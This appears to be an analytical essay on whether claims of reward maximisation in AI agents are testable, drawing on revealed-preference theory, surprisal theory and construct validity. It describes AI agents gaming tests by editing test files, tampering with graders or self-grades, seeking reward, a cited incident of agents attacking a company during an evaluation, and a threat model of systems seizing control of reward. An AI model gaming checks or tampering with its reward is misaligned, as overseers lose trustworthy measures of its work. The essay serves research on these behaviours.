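With stricter limits on the form of the reward, the claim that a system maximises reward can rule out some behaviour. Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to the one next door at each step, and its reward can depend only on which room it is in. If one room gave more reward than the other, the robot would do best to go there and stay. A robot that keeps moving back and forth can therefore be maximising such a reward only if both rooms give the same amount, which rules out the claim that it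 is maximising a reward for being in a favourite room.

Budgets can likewise make utility testable. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves of bread. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys one apple and two loaves. On Tuesday an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and she buys two apples and one loaf.

Monday: chosen basket 1·1 + 2·2 = 5; other basket 1·2 + 2·1 = 4
Tuesday: chosen basket 2·2 + 1·1 = 5; other basket 2·1 + 1·2 = 4

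On both days, the basket she didn't buy cost less than the one she bought. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining money on a third apple. If she always prefers more food to less, she must have liked Monday's basket better. By the same reasoning, she liked Tuesday's basket better on Tuesday, so no stable ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a general version of this test. Let xᵢ be the basket that someone buys on occasion i and pᵢ the prices at the time. Some utility function that always increases with the quantity of goods fits all the purchases if, and only if, there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of occasions i and j,

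Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ · (cost of xⱼ at pᵢ − cost of xᵢ at pᵢ)

Uᵢ is the utility of basket i, and λᵢ is the value of a little extra money when the shopper bought it. With Monday as 1 and Tuesday as 2, the shopper's purchases require U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Since λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, each basket would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible.

The test must require that more is better, because otherwise a constant utility would fit any choices the shopper made, just as a constant reward fits anything a robot does. The test also assumes that her tastes did not change overnight. She may have chosen differently on Tuesday because she had a guest who likes apples. But if she went back to Monday's basket whenever Monday's prices returned, a series of guests would be an unlikely explanation.

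Passing such a test may be only weak evidence of stable preferences. Suppose a shopper has 5 to spend each day, picks a random amount of the cheaper good between 0 and 5 units, and spends the rest on the other good. She contradicts herself only if she picks less than 5/3 units on both days. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so she would pass eight times out of nine despite having no stable preferences. If only income changes and prices stay the same, any purchases that use up the budget will pass. A demanding test needs many budgets with different relative prices.

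### Surprisal theory

People read some words more slowly than others. According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of a word depends on its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. A language model, in the sense of any assignment of probabilities to strings of words, supplies the probability. If d(u | c) is the difficulty of word u in context c, and q is the language model, then

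d(u | c) = −a · log q(u | c) + b(c)

where a is a positive constant and b(c) is a baseline that may differ between contexts. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this equation rules out nothing until someone specifies q. For any pattern of difficulty, he constructs a language model that fits it:

q(u | c) = exp(−d(u | c)) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the sum of exp(−d) over all possible next words, so the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −log q = d + log Z(c), which is the equation of surprisal theory with a = 1 and b(c) = −log Z(c).

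Suppose only "mat", "roof" and "moon" can follow "the cat sat on the", and their difficulties d for readers are 1, 2 and 3. The construction gives the words probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 lower than the word's difficulty. If "moon" had been the easiest word and "mat" the hardest, the construction would have swapped their probabilities, and the theory would have fitted just as well.

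The proof needs a condition that keeps the model from assigning probability to sentences that never end. The condition holds if the difficulty of finishing a sentence stays below some limit however long the sentence grows, which seems to be true of real readers. The freedom to choose a new baseline for each context matters more. With a = 1 and b = 0, the three words would need probabilities of about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. These add up to only 0.55, not 1, so no language model could fit. A version of surprisal theory that fixed both a and b for all contexts would therefore rule out some data, but Cotterell notes that researchers usually let the baseline vary.

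Cotterell does not accuse surprisal theory's founders of accepting any model that fits. In 2001 John Hale limited the choice to probabilistic grammars because he thought readers use grammatical rules directly. Later researchers moved to neural networks, often without arguing that the networks resemble a human reader. Cotterell thinks they assumed, without saying so, that the right model is the distribution that produced the training text. He compares this assumption to the propensity interpretation of fitness, because researchers can estimate such a distribution from text without looking at reading times.

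The assumption also makes surprisal theory falsifiable, since it implies that the true distribution of the text should predict reading times best. Cotterell says that Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found evidence against this in 2023. As language models grew larger, their surprisals predicted reading times better up to a point and then worse, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Oh and colleagues found the same decline with four families of models and four collections of reading data. They later found it even in models trained without the passages that people read in the experiments.

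This evidence counts against the usual way of choosing the model, but surprisal theory could still hold if the model were chosen differently. Cotterell adds that the argument assumes the largest models come close to the true distribution of the text. If they only approach the best approximation their design allows, the true distribution could still be the best predictor. A collection of everyday speech might also work where web text failed.

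Cotterell proposes deriving the model from facts about readers that researchers can establish without reading times, such as the limits of memory. Michael Hahn and colleagues did part of this in 2022. They worked out what a reader with limited memory should retain of a sentence to predict the next word, and three experiments on sentences with nested clauses confirmed their predictions. But the probabilities came from GPT-2, a language model not designed to resemble a reader. Cotterell also warns against explaining each failure by some unspecified limit on memory or attention, because such limits could then fit any data, just as q did.

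His demand that researchers choose a model without using any reading times seems stricter than necessary. Meehl's Martian discovered from a rat's behaviour that seeds were a reinforcer, then used this to predict other behaviour. Researchers could similarly fit a language model to reading times for some sentences, freeze it, and predict the times for others. The exponential construction can't make such predictions, because it calculates a word's probability from the word's difficulty.

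A model fitted in this way can fail. Ryo Yoshida and colleagues trained language models on reading times for garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first. The models reproduced the slowdown in such sentences, but not the finding that people read "the reporter who the senator attacked" more slowly than "the reporter who attacked the senator". If the researchers had then trained the models on these phrases too, and done the same after every later failure, no reading time could have counted against the theory.

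### Fixing the reward before looking at the behaviour

The claim that a model maximises reward is just as empty when people infer the reward from the behaviour they want to explain. A reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent did will fit any record of its actions.

The claim that an agent maximises reward is testable if researchers specify the reward before they observe the agent's behaviour, for instance by publishing the grader's code. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a faulty function, and the grader runs a copy of the tests that the agent can't access, so editing the visible test file earns no reward. If the agent could have repaired the function but in 60% of runs edits the test file and leaves the function broken, it is not maximising this reward.

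This proviso serves the same purpose as Meehl's requirement that a response be learnable, and it also needs a separate check, because otherwise a defender could attribute any failure to lack of skill. Researchers could give the agent similar faulty functions without a test file to edit and see how often it repairs them. No trained model earns the maximum every time, so the defender should also say beforehand how close the agent has to come.

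When nobody outside the developer can see the grader, researchers can infer a reward from the agent's behaviour on some tasks and hold it fixed for others. Suppose a reward for passing tests and writing short programs fits the first hundred tasks. The researchers can write down how much weight it gives to each, then predict what the agent will do on new tasks where the shortest program fails a test. A failed prediction counts against the inferred reward, and anyone who then revises the reward needs new tasks to test the revision.

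Afriat's method could refute a whole class of rewards without specifying a particular one. Suppose an agent may take five steps per task. In one set of tasks, fixing a bug takes one step and writing a new test takes two. In another set, these numbers are reversed. If the agent consistently fixes one bug and writes two tests in the first set, but fixes two bugs and writes one test in the second, it has repeated the shopper's contradiction. No fixed reward that depends only on the numbers of fixes and tests, and always increases with both, could explain its choices. A reward for doing whatever takes more steps still could, so researchers would have to test that explanation separately.

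## Reward hacking, reward optimisation and reward-seeking

Researchers may know exactly what a grader rewards and watch an agent cheat to get it, yet still not know what the agent was aiming at. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, predicted in 2022 that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly want reward. In a December 2025 post, he says people keep asking whether cheating by recent language models has proved him wrong. He had drafted an admission that it partly had before he remembered that his prediction was not about this kind of cheating.

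### Hacking, tampering, optimising and seeking

An agent hacks its reward when it obtains high reward in a way its developers did not intend, whatever its motives. Turner traces confusion about the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" both for finding unintended solutions to a task, which Turner calls specification gaming, and for trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A system whose main aim is to increase the reward signal in this second sense is a reward optimiser.

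*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The definition excludes agents that merely exploit a badly designed reward function. The coding agent that changes the expected answer in a test file is tampering with the reward function if the grader runs that file. An agent can also tamper with the information that reaches the reward function, for example by resetting the timer when the grader rewards fast code.

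A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker may value reward in itself or want it as a means to something else, such as being deployed.

The coding agent can show any one of these without the others. In each variant below, its task is still to write a function that rejects impossible dates, and one unit test checks 30 February.

| What the agent does | Hacking | Tampering | Seeking | Optimising |
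|---|---|---|---|---|
| From habit, it writes a function that rejects 30 February and accepts every other date. The test passes. | Yes | No | No | No |
| It thinks the test is mistaken and "corrects" the file that the grader runs, but a typing error crashes the grader, which returns 0. | No | Yes | No | No |
| It works out what the grader checks and writes a correct function, because a good score will get it deployed. | No | No | Yes | No |
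| It wants reward above all else, but has no idea how its grader works and writes a correct function as usual. | No | No | No | Yes |

The last case is artificial, because an agent that wants reward above all else will use whatever it knows about its grader. In practice, reward optimisers are therefore also reward-seekers. An evaluator can detect hacking and tampering from the reward log and the changed files, but not reward-seeking or reward optimisation.

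### The argument that reinforcement learning makes reward maximisers

Developers would not need to look for the agent's aim if the training method settled it. One argument for the danger of reinforcement learning assumes that it does:

1. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.
2. A system that comes out of reinforcement learning therefore aims to maximise its reward.
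3. The best strategy for such a system is to take control of its reward, if it can, and stop people from interfering.
4. A sufficiently capable system will therefore try to do this.

The claim about the best strategy has mathematical support. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple case. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. The agent can always tamper instead and receive 1. With later rewards discounted by a γ below 1, an agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest total possible. An agent that does honest work once and then acts as well as it can collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least

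1/(1 − γ) − (r + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − r

which is greater than zero. The proof identifies the policy that earns the most reward. Whether training finds that policy is another question, and so is whether the trained model aims at reward.

The weak step is inferring what the trained system aims at from what the algorithm looks for. A definition can make this inference seem automatic. Everitt and colleagues state in a footnote that they call any agent that optimises a reward signal a reinforcement learning agent, which makes "reinforcement learning agents optimise reward" true by definition. This is harmless in their paper, which analyses the incentives such an agent would have, but it does not follow that a language model trained partly by reinforcement learning is such an agent. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner finds the same inference in influential books. He quotes the philosopher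 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes reinforcement learning methods as typically creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal.

Another possible support is the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be well described as maximising some reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the dogmas of their field. Even if it is true, it does not help the argument, because the reward that describes an agent's goal may not be the reward used in training. An agent that loves tidy code may be described as maximising a reward for tidiness, even if its grader rewarded only passed tests.

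Turner's December post attributes the claim that reinforcement learning yields reward maximisers "by definition" to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now works on AI safety. Bengio's wording is more careful in several places. In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he discusses AI systems that realise they can cheat to maximise their reward, and calls this an interesting case. In a talk that December, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio 2023), he imagined an AI whose reward comes from people pressing a key. He said it "might just take control of the keyboard", and called this "a kind of cartoon scenario".

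His joint papers also make conditional claims. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues) describes the incentives that follow from giving an advanced system the objective of maximising its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states that self-preservation combined with reward tampering is the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if it is feasible. Like Africa and Ting's proof, this claim is about the best strategy, and it can be true even if no trained model ever adopts that strategy.

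"By definition" therefore seems to be Turner's gloss. He may have had good reason for it. He heard Bengio speak at an alignment workshop, apparently the one in December 2023, and remembered the slides as claiming that trained systems maximise reward by default. By his account, Bengio was incredulous that Turner disagreed, and only later seemed to soften the claim.

### Tampering without an aim

Africa and Ting also tested what happens when tampering is easy. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and the grade was its reward. In a second, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended on the true quality of the answer. In a third, the model received the same reward as in the second but did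 not grade itself.

The effect was largest in summarisation. When its own grade was the reward, Llama's reward rose close to 1 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades were not the reward, and by about 0.92 when they were.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to corrupt its own reward measurement without making it a reward optimiser. The grade is part of the model's output, so the training algorithm strengthens high grades directly, as it would any other words that came before high reward. A model with no notion of reward would learn the same thing. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so it had not given up the task for reward.

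### Turner's objection of 2022

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the general argument that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these usually concern something other than reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise, grasp and carry the rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button strengthens whatever it has just done, but this gives it no reason to seize the button, because computations about the button never guided the behaviour that training strengthened. A robot could become a reward optimiser if computations about reward already guided its behaviour, since training could then strengthen them.

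One reply is that developers keep the systems that earn the most reward, and so select for systems that aim at it. Turner answers that being selected for something does not imply aiming at it, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness. He adds that selection for reward also favours everything correlated with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Sober would call this selection of a trait, a term that leaves open which trait caused the agent to be selected.

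The comparison with evolution shows that the inference is invalid, but its conclusion could still be true. Turner acknowledges that reinforcement learning might produce reward optimisers, but says the selection argument is not enough to establish that it does.

Another reply appeals to theorems showing that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that these assume conditions that real training does not meet. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, an algorithm that satisfied those conditions would send the agent to get it. People who have never tried the drug do not go looking for it, and an AI that tried every possible action to learn its reward would soon destroy itself.

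Turner exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by construction, from the essay's argument. In 2023 he narrowed the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without learning to predict how the world will respond. This scope still seems to include language models, contrary to what some readers concluded, because one of the methods he names, PPO, is a standard way to train them. Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument.

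In 2022 Turner argued that reward could become a system's primary goal only if the system started to seek it early in reinforcement learning, when it would not yet know what reward was and so could not learn to seek it. He has since dropped this argument. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner had admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case.

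He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, for two further reasons. A model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and later act on it because it takes itself to be a smart AI. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

### What observed cheating shows

Turner argued in December 2025 that people classify an action as reward hacking because of the reward it obtained and the route it took. An agent that hard-codes the expected outputs may do so out of habit, because it believes its developers want this, or because it wants reward. The label is correct in every case, so a large number of such actions is not evidence that models aim at reward unless that aim predicts the actions better than the alternatives do. He describes the cheating observed so far as "basically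 pure specification gaming".

A model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive either. Suppose the coding agent writes that it should edit the test to get a higher reward. Turner lists several possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. This provides better evidence than such remarks, but it doesn't distinguish between the last two explanations, because reward-seeking by definition covers both.

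Turner goes further and says that, as far as anyone can tell, language models are not trying to maximise their reward signals. His main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to gradually nudge a version of Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials (0.02%), even though the reward function was plainly broken. He may have counted only some of the cases, but ten times as many would still be about 0.24%.

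Bengio and colleagues cite the same study as a warning, because a leading developer had already seen a model try, unsuccessfully, to tamper with its reward. The two readings are compatible, since a few attempts show that tampering can happen and a rate far below 1% is still evidence against a model that reliably tampers when it can.

The low rate is weaker evidence about the model's goals. A reward optimiser might leave its reward function alone because it did not notice that it could change it or expected to be caught. To rule this out, researchers would have to show separately that the model understood the opportunity and thought it safe. The study is also more than two years old, and Turner notes that it tested only tampering. An agent that chooses legitimate actions because they score best is also optimising reward, and he knew of no experimental data on that.

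### Two predictions that could fail

Turner makes two predictions that observation could refute. The first is that nobody will train a system with reinforcement learning and have it turn into a reward optimiser without being pushed to. He would accept that he was wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication showed a system that met all of these conditions:

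- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely find unintended ways to complete the task.

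The second prediction is about the source of such behaviour. It fails if the first prediction fails and researchers also show that stereotypes about AI were not responsible. They could do this by reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI, or by removing the stereotype of badly behaved AIs with a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable and finding that the behaviour persists. They could also provide a credible analysis showing that the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour.

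Turner said in advance what would count against his predictions and how often it would have to happen, as Popper asked theorists to do. The requirement to influence the reward signal is necessary, because an agent that always writes the expected outputs into its code would otherwise meet the 70% threshold through specification gaming alone. But it also excludes reward optimisers that never tamper with the signal, which Turner accepts are possible. A model could have its score as its only goal and earn it entirely by gaming tasks, without falsifying either prediction.

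The criteria would also count a model as a reward optimiser if it chose reward over the task as a means to something else. This fits the 2022 essay's definition, which requires only that an agent reliably make that choice, whether or not it represents reward internally. It fits less well with the essay's claim that trained agents will not come to value reward intrinsically, because the prediction could fail without quite refuting that claim.

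Turner makes two other claims that he says would hold even if both predictions failed. The first is that reward is not by definition an agent's aim, and the second is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He is right to separate these claims from the predictions. The first concerns what follows from the meaning of "reinforcement learning", so a single trained reward optimiser would not affect it.

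### Aiming to solve the task

A reader of the December post described current models in a way that fits neither of Turner's categories well. On this view, OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", and it will try strange methods that training never explicitly rewarded if they match its sense of what counts as a solution. That sense is closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intend, because it can include tampering with test code. The reader doubted that o3 would seize control of the reward signal if it could, and thought it wanted to solve the task in this sense only in certain kinds of coding work. But if the trend continued, more capable models might become at least partly fitness-seekers, with many of the dangers of pure reward optimisers.

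This account can be tested. Suppose the coding agent can either edit the test so that it passes or change the number in the file where its grade is stored. A reward optimiser would choose whichever option it thought more likely to raise its reward. An agent that wants to solve the task, in o3's loose sense, might edit the test but should have no interest in the stored number. If the coding agent changed the number as readily as it edited the test, that would be evidence against the reader's account.

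The difference between gaming and tampering is less clear in practice than Turner's terms suggest. Another reader mentioned an AI that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This could be an unintended solution or an attack on the reward. A third reader answered that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, in which case Everitt and colleagues would classify the act as tampering with the reward function's information. But Turner's second category covers attempts to raise the reward signal for its own sake, and overwriting the timer does not show that the AI was doing that.

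In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked, not by stealing answer keys. This supports reward-seeking, although an evaluation score is a reward only if developers use it for training. It doesn't show that the agents valued a passing score for its own sake.

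## Construct validity and evidence that only restates a definition

METR could read the agents' messages but had to infer the agents' goals. Psychologists, likewise, can only infer anxiety and intelligence from signs such as sweating palms or answers to puzzles. They call such an unobserved property a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct and not something else.

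### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to show that a test measures what it is said to measure. Five years earlier, Meehl had defended the law of effect against the charge of circularity. An employer who tests how well applicants handle blocks can compare their scores with their later output, without a theory of what the test measures. A psychologist who says that a questionnaire measures anxiety has no such standard, because even a psychiatrist's rating is inferred from signs and may be no better than the questionnaire.

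Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a test against a nomological network, a system of laws that connect the construct it is meant to measure with other constructs and with what people can observe. In their view, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws must involve observations, or nothing could count against the network.

They illustrate the method with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Suppose researchers then find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims, values or social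 class. Ambition could explain the sweating, but it doesn't fit the other findings.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one, which is Duhem's problem again. Researchers may revise whichever part they think is weakest, but Cronbach and Meehl want them to collect fresh data before they publish the revision. The rule is essential because the network defines the construct, so changing a law after a failure in effect changes what "anxiety" means. Without the rule, a researcher could drop every law that failed and be left with a perfectly confirmed network.

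Correct predictions are stronger evidence of what a test measures when they are varied. One personality scale was developed using psychiatric patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality, but professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone also had raised scores on it. Clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results, and few other explanations of what it measures would fit both.

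Psychologists cite this method more often than they use it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them have used such networks to quantify validity, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Agreement between different methods

Two tests can agree for reasons unrelated to the construct. If both are questionnaires, people who like to make a good impression may score well on both. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. For convergent validity, measures of the same trait by different methods should agree. For discriminant validity, they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method.

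Suppose researchers measure honesty and caution in fifty language models, once with a questionnaire and once by watching the models do realistic tasks. The invented correlations below show a good result and a bad one.

| Pair of measures | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty by questionnaire, honesty by observation | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Honesty by questionnaire, caution by questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.80 |
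| Honesty by questionnaire, caution by observation | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If a model's questionnaire answers about honesty predict its answers about caution much better than they predict its honesty in practice, the questionnaire is probably measuring something common to both sets of answers, such as a tendency to give approved answers.

### Whether the property has to cause the score

In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the network approach to validity entirely. They hold that a test is valid for measuring a property if and only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may be evidence that a test is valid, but they are not what makes it valid.

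In Sober's toy, the balls' colour and size always go together, so colour would count as a valid test of size if validity depended only on a network of correlations. On Borsboom's view, colour is not a valid test of size, because being small does not make a ball green.

Borsboom's account also raises a problem for outcome definitions. If "aligned" only means "gets a high score from this grader", alignment cannot cause the score because the two are the same thing, and the benchmark has no separate property to measure.

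But the causal condition is too lenient by itself. Being tall tends to make people heavier, but a bathroom scale is a poor test of height. Researchers also need to know how much of the variation in scores the property produces, and Cronbach and Meehl suggested a way to set limits on that share. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on problems that call for creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would therefore lie between 36% and 84%.

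For safety tests, I would combine the two accounts

 by treating Borsboom's causal claim as the thing to establish and the network of predictions as the means of establishing it.

### Smedslund's charge against self-efficacy

A network can look well confirmed because some of its laws only relate a concept to itself under another name. The psychologist Jan Smedslund argued that this happens in much of psychology. He built a system of definitions, axioms and theorems from the common-sense psychology in everyday language. According to *What is psychologic?*, the system is meant to tell apart relationships that follow from the meanings of words and relationships that only observation can establish. Smedslund called experiments on the first kind pseudo-empirical. An example would be an experiment that tests whether people feel surprised when something unexpected happens to them.

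In 1978 he applied this to Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, a person's belief that he or she can carry out a particular action. The theory's claims, as Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, states them, are that people avoid activities they think are beyond them, and that those with a strong sense of efficacy try harder and persist longer. Smedslund recast the theory as a set of common-sense theorems. A simplified version of one argument runs:

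1. Nobody can intentionally try to do something while believing that success is impossible.
2. A person with no self-efficacy for a task believes that he or she cannot succeed at it.
3. So a person with no self-efficacy for a task will not try to do it.

If someone said she could not possibly touch a snake and then tried to touch it, we would conclude that she had changed her mind or had not meant what she said. An experiment in which people who believe they cannot touch a snake do not try therefore tests only whether the researchers measured belief and effort properly.

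Bandura answered in the same journal that year, defending the theory as one that needs empirical verification, and Smedslund replied that some psychological theories are not empirical. Bandura (1984) later replied to other critics, Eastman and Marzillier, in *Recycling Misconceptions of Perceived Self-Efficacy*. He maintained that efficacy beliefs contribute to performance as well as predict it, and cited converging evidence that many different influences work through these beliefs.

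Some of the evidence addresses the rival explanation that people perform to match the efficacy rating they have just given. *Social Demand* (2015) cites studies from 1978 to 1981 in which people performed the same whether or not they had rated their efficacy beforehand, and whether they gave the ratings in public or in private.

### Whether Bandura's reply succeeds

These studies make it less likely that the ratings cause the match, but they don't address Smedslund's objection, which is about what the words mean. Collecting more cases in which confident people try harder doesn't help either, because if the connection is a matter of logic, every competent experiment will show it.

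Bandura has a stronger case for claims that add something to the definition. One such claim is that helping a frightened person handle a snake raises her self-efficacy more than letting her watch someone else do it. This is a testable claim, since watching might have worked just as well. Whether a rating given today predicts what someone will do next week is also a question of fact. Smedslund could accept both points, because his theorems concern what people believe at the time they act, and he expected observations to show whether a researcher's procedures measure those beliefs.

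The best evidence that Bandura's self-efficacy theory contains more than logical truths is that some researchers think part of it is false. Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues argued that high self-efficacy can lower later performance, because people who feel sure of success may put in less effort. *Television Is Still "Easy" and Print Is Still "Tough"?*, a review of research on mental effort, reports that they questioned a core proposition of the theory based on their findings. If confidence sometimes reduces effort, then it is not a logical truth that more self-efficacy leads to more effort.

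If complacency is common sense too, as Smedslund might answer, then there are common-sense reasons to expect both more effort and less, and only observation can show which prevails in a given task. His argument works for someone who is certain of failure, but it doesn't extend to the difference between fairly confident and very confident people, which is of most practical interest.

Bandura disputed the contrary findings, and in 2012 he published a table of methodological faults in the studies, including poor measurement of self-efficacy. Vancouver replied, on a page hosted by Ohio University, that 15 of the 20 faults attributed to his papers were wholly or mostly imaginary and the other five were trivial. Whoever is right, a theory remains testable only if its defenders judge supporting studies by the same standards as contrary ones.

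### Exceptions and separate measurements

Smedslund later extended his charge to developmental psychology, applying it to the first five empirical studies in an issue of *Child Development*. One was by Peter Fonagy and colleagues, who had interviewed expectant mothers about their own childhood attachments and observed, a year after the birth, how securely the infants were attached. The two classifications matched in 75% of 96 cases. Van IJzendoorn (1995), in *Psycho-Logic*, objected that this could not be a tautology, because the researchers had assessed mothers and infants by different methods, more than a year apart, and a quarter of the pairs did not match.

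The mismatches are weaker evidence than he suggests, because measurement error would produce some even if the connection were true by definition. His evidence from Israeli kibbutzim is better, because a connection that was true by definition would not depend on where infants sleep. In kibbutzim where infants slept in common rooms away from their parents, parents whose interviews indicated a secure outlook often had insecurely attached infants.

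Separate measurements matter because a questionnaire can make a link between the meanings of its questions look like an empirical finding. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) reviews studies in which computer programs predicted survey results from the wording of the questions alone. For the most widely used leadership questionnaire, programs working from the English text predicted about 80 to 90% of the pattern of responses from Norwegians who answered in Norwegian.

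These programs can also fail to predict results, so the charge is testable. In the original study, *Predicting Survey Responses*, wording explained most of the variation in management surveys but did not significantly explain the results of a personality test. *Is psychological science progressing?* proposes using such predictions as a baseline and counting only significant departures from it as discoveries.

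However, a program can predict one statement from another even when neither logically implies the other. Arnulf and colleagues illustrate their method with the statements "It is raining" and "The lawn is wet", which a program rates as closely related. That rain wets lawns is a fact about the world, and the program has picked up the connection because people who know this fact write about it. A high baseline therefore shows that a survey has added little to what we already believed, which is a weaker criticism than Smedslund's.

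### When support goes beyond the definition

These disputes suggest four conditions under which evidence for a property supports more than a definition.

1. Researchers can identify the property without using the outcome that it should explain, as Meehl's Martian could identify seeds as a reinforcer before trying them on a new response.
2. The prediction could have failed, given what the words mean and how the researchers took their measurements.
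3. Rival explanations predict a different result.
4. A method with different sources of error gives the same answer.

Probability theory shows why they matter. If H is the claim, H′ a rival and E the evidence, then

odds of H against H′ after E = odds before E × P(E | H) / P(E | H′)

When E follows from definitions alone, its probability is 1 under both H and H′, so observing it does not change the odds of H over H′. The odds also stay the same when E could have failed but is equally likely under both. If E has a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.3 under H′, observing it triples the odds. A second test with the same probabilities triples them again only if its errors are independent of the first test's errors, and it adds almost no evidence if it repeats them.

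### A benchmark that shares its grader with training

Suppose developers train a coding agent with a language model grader that reads a record of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 for "alignment". They then build a benchmark of new tasks and score the agent's attempts with a copy of the same grader. During training, the agent's average benchmark score rises from 60 to 90.

The result shows that the training carried over to new tasks, since scores on those could have stayed flat. But an agent that had only learned what this grader rewards would have improved just as much. Training against a grader is a thorough form of coaching, and Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching pupils for tests. The test may well measure intellectual ability if coaching improves their schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores improve.

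The covariance formula for selection shows how misleading the benchmark can be. Let the grader's score be R = T + B, where T reflects the quality the developers want and B reflects the grader's bias, such as a liking for confident summaries. Suppose T and B vary independently. Under exponential reweighting, the average of any trait rises at a rate equal to its covariance with R, so

- true quality T rises at the rate Var(T)
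- bias B rises at the rate Var(B)
- the benchmark score rises at the rate Var(T) + Var(B)
- the score from another grader, T + B′, rises at the rate Var(T) + Cov(B, B′), if B′ is unrelated to T

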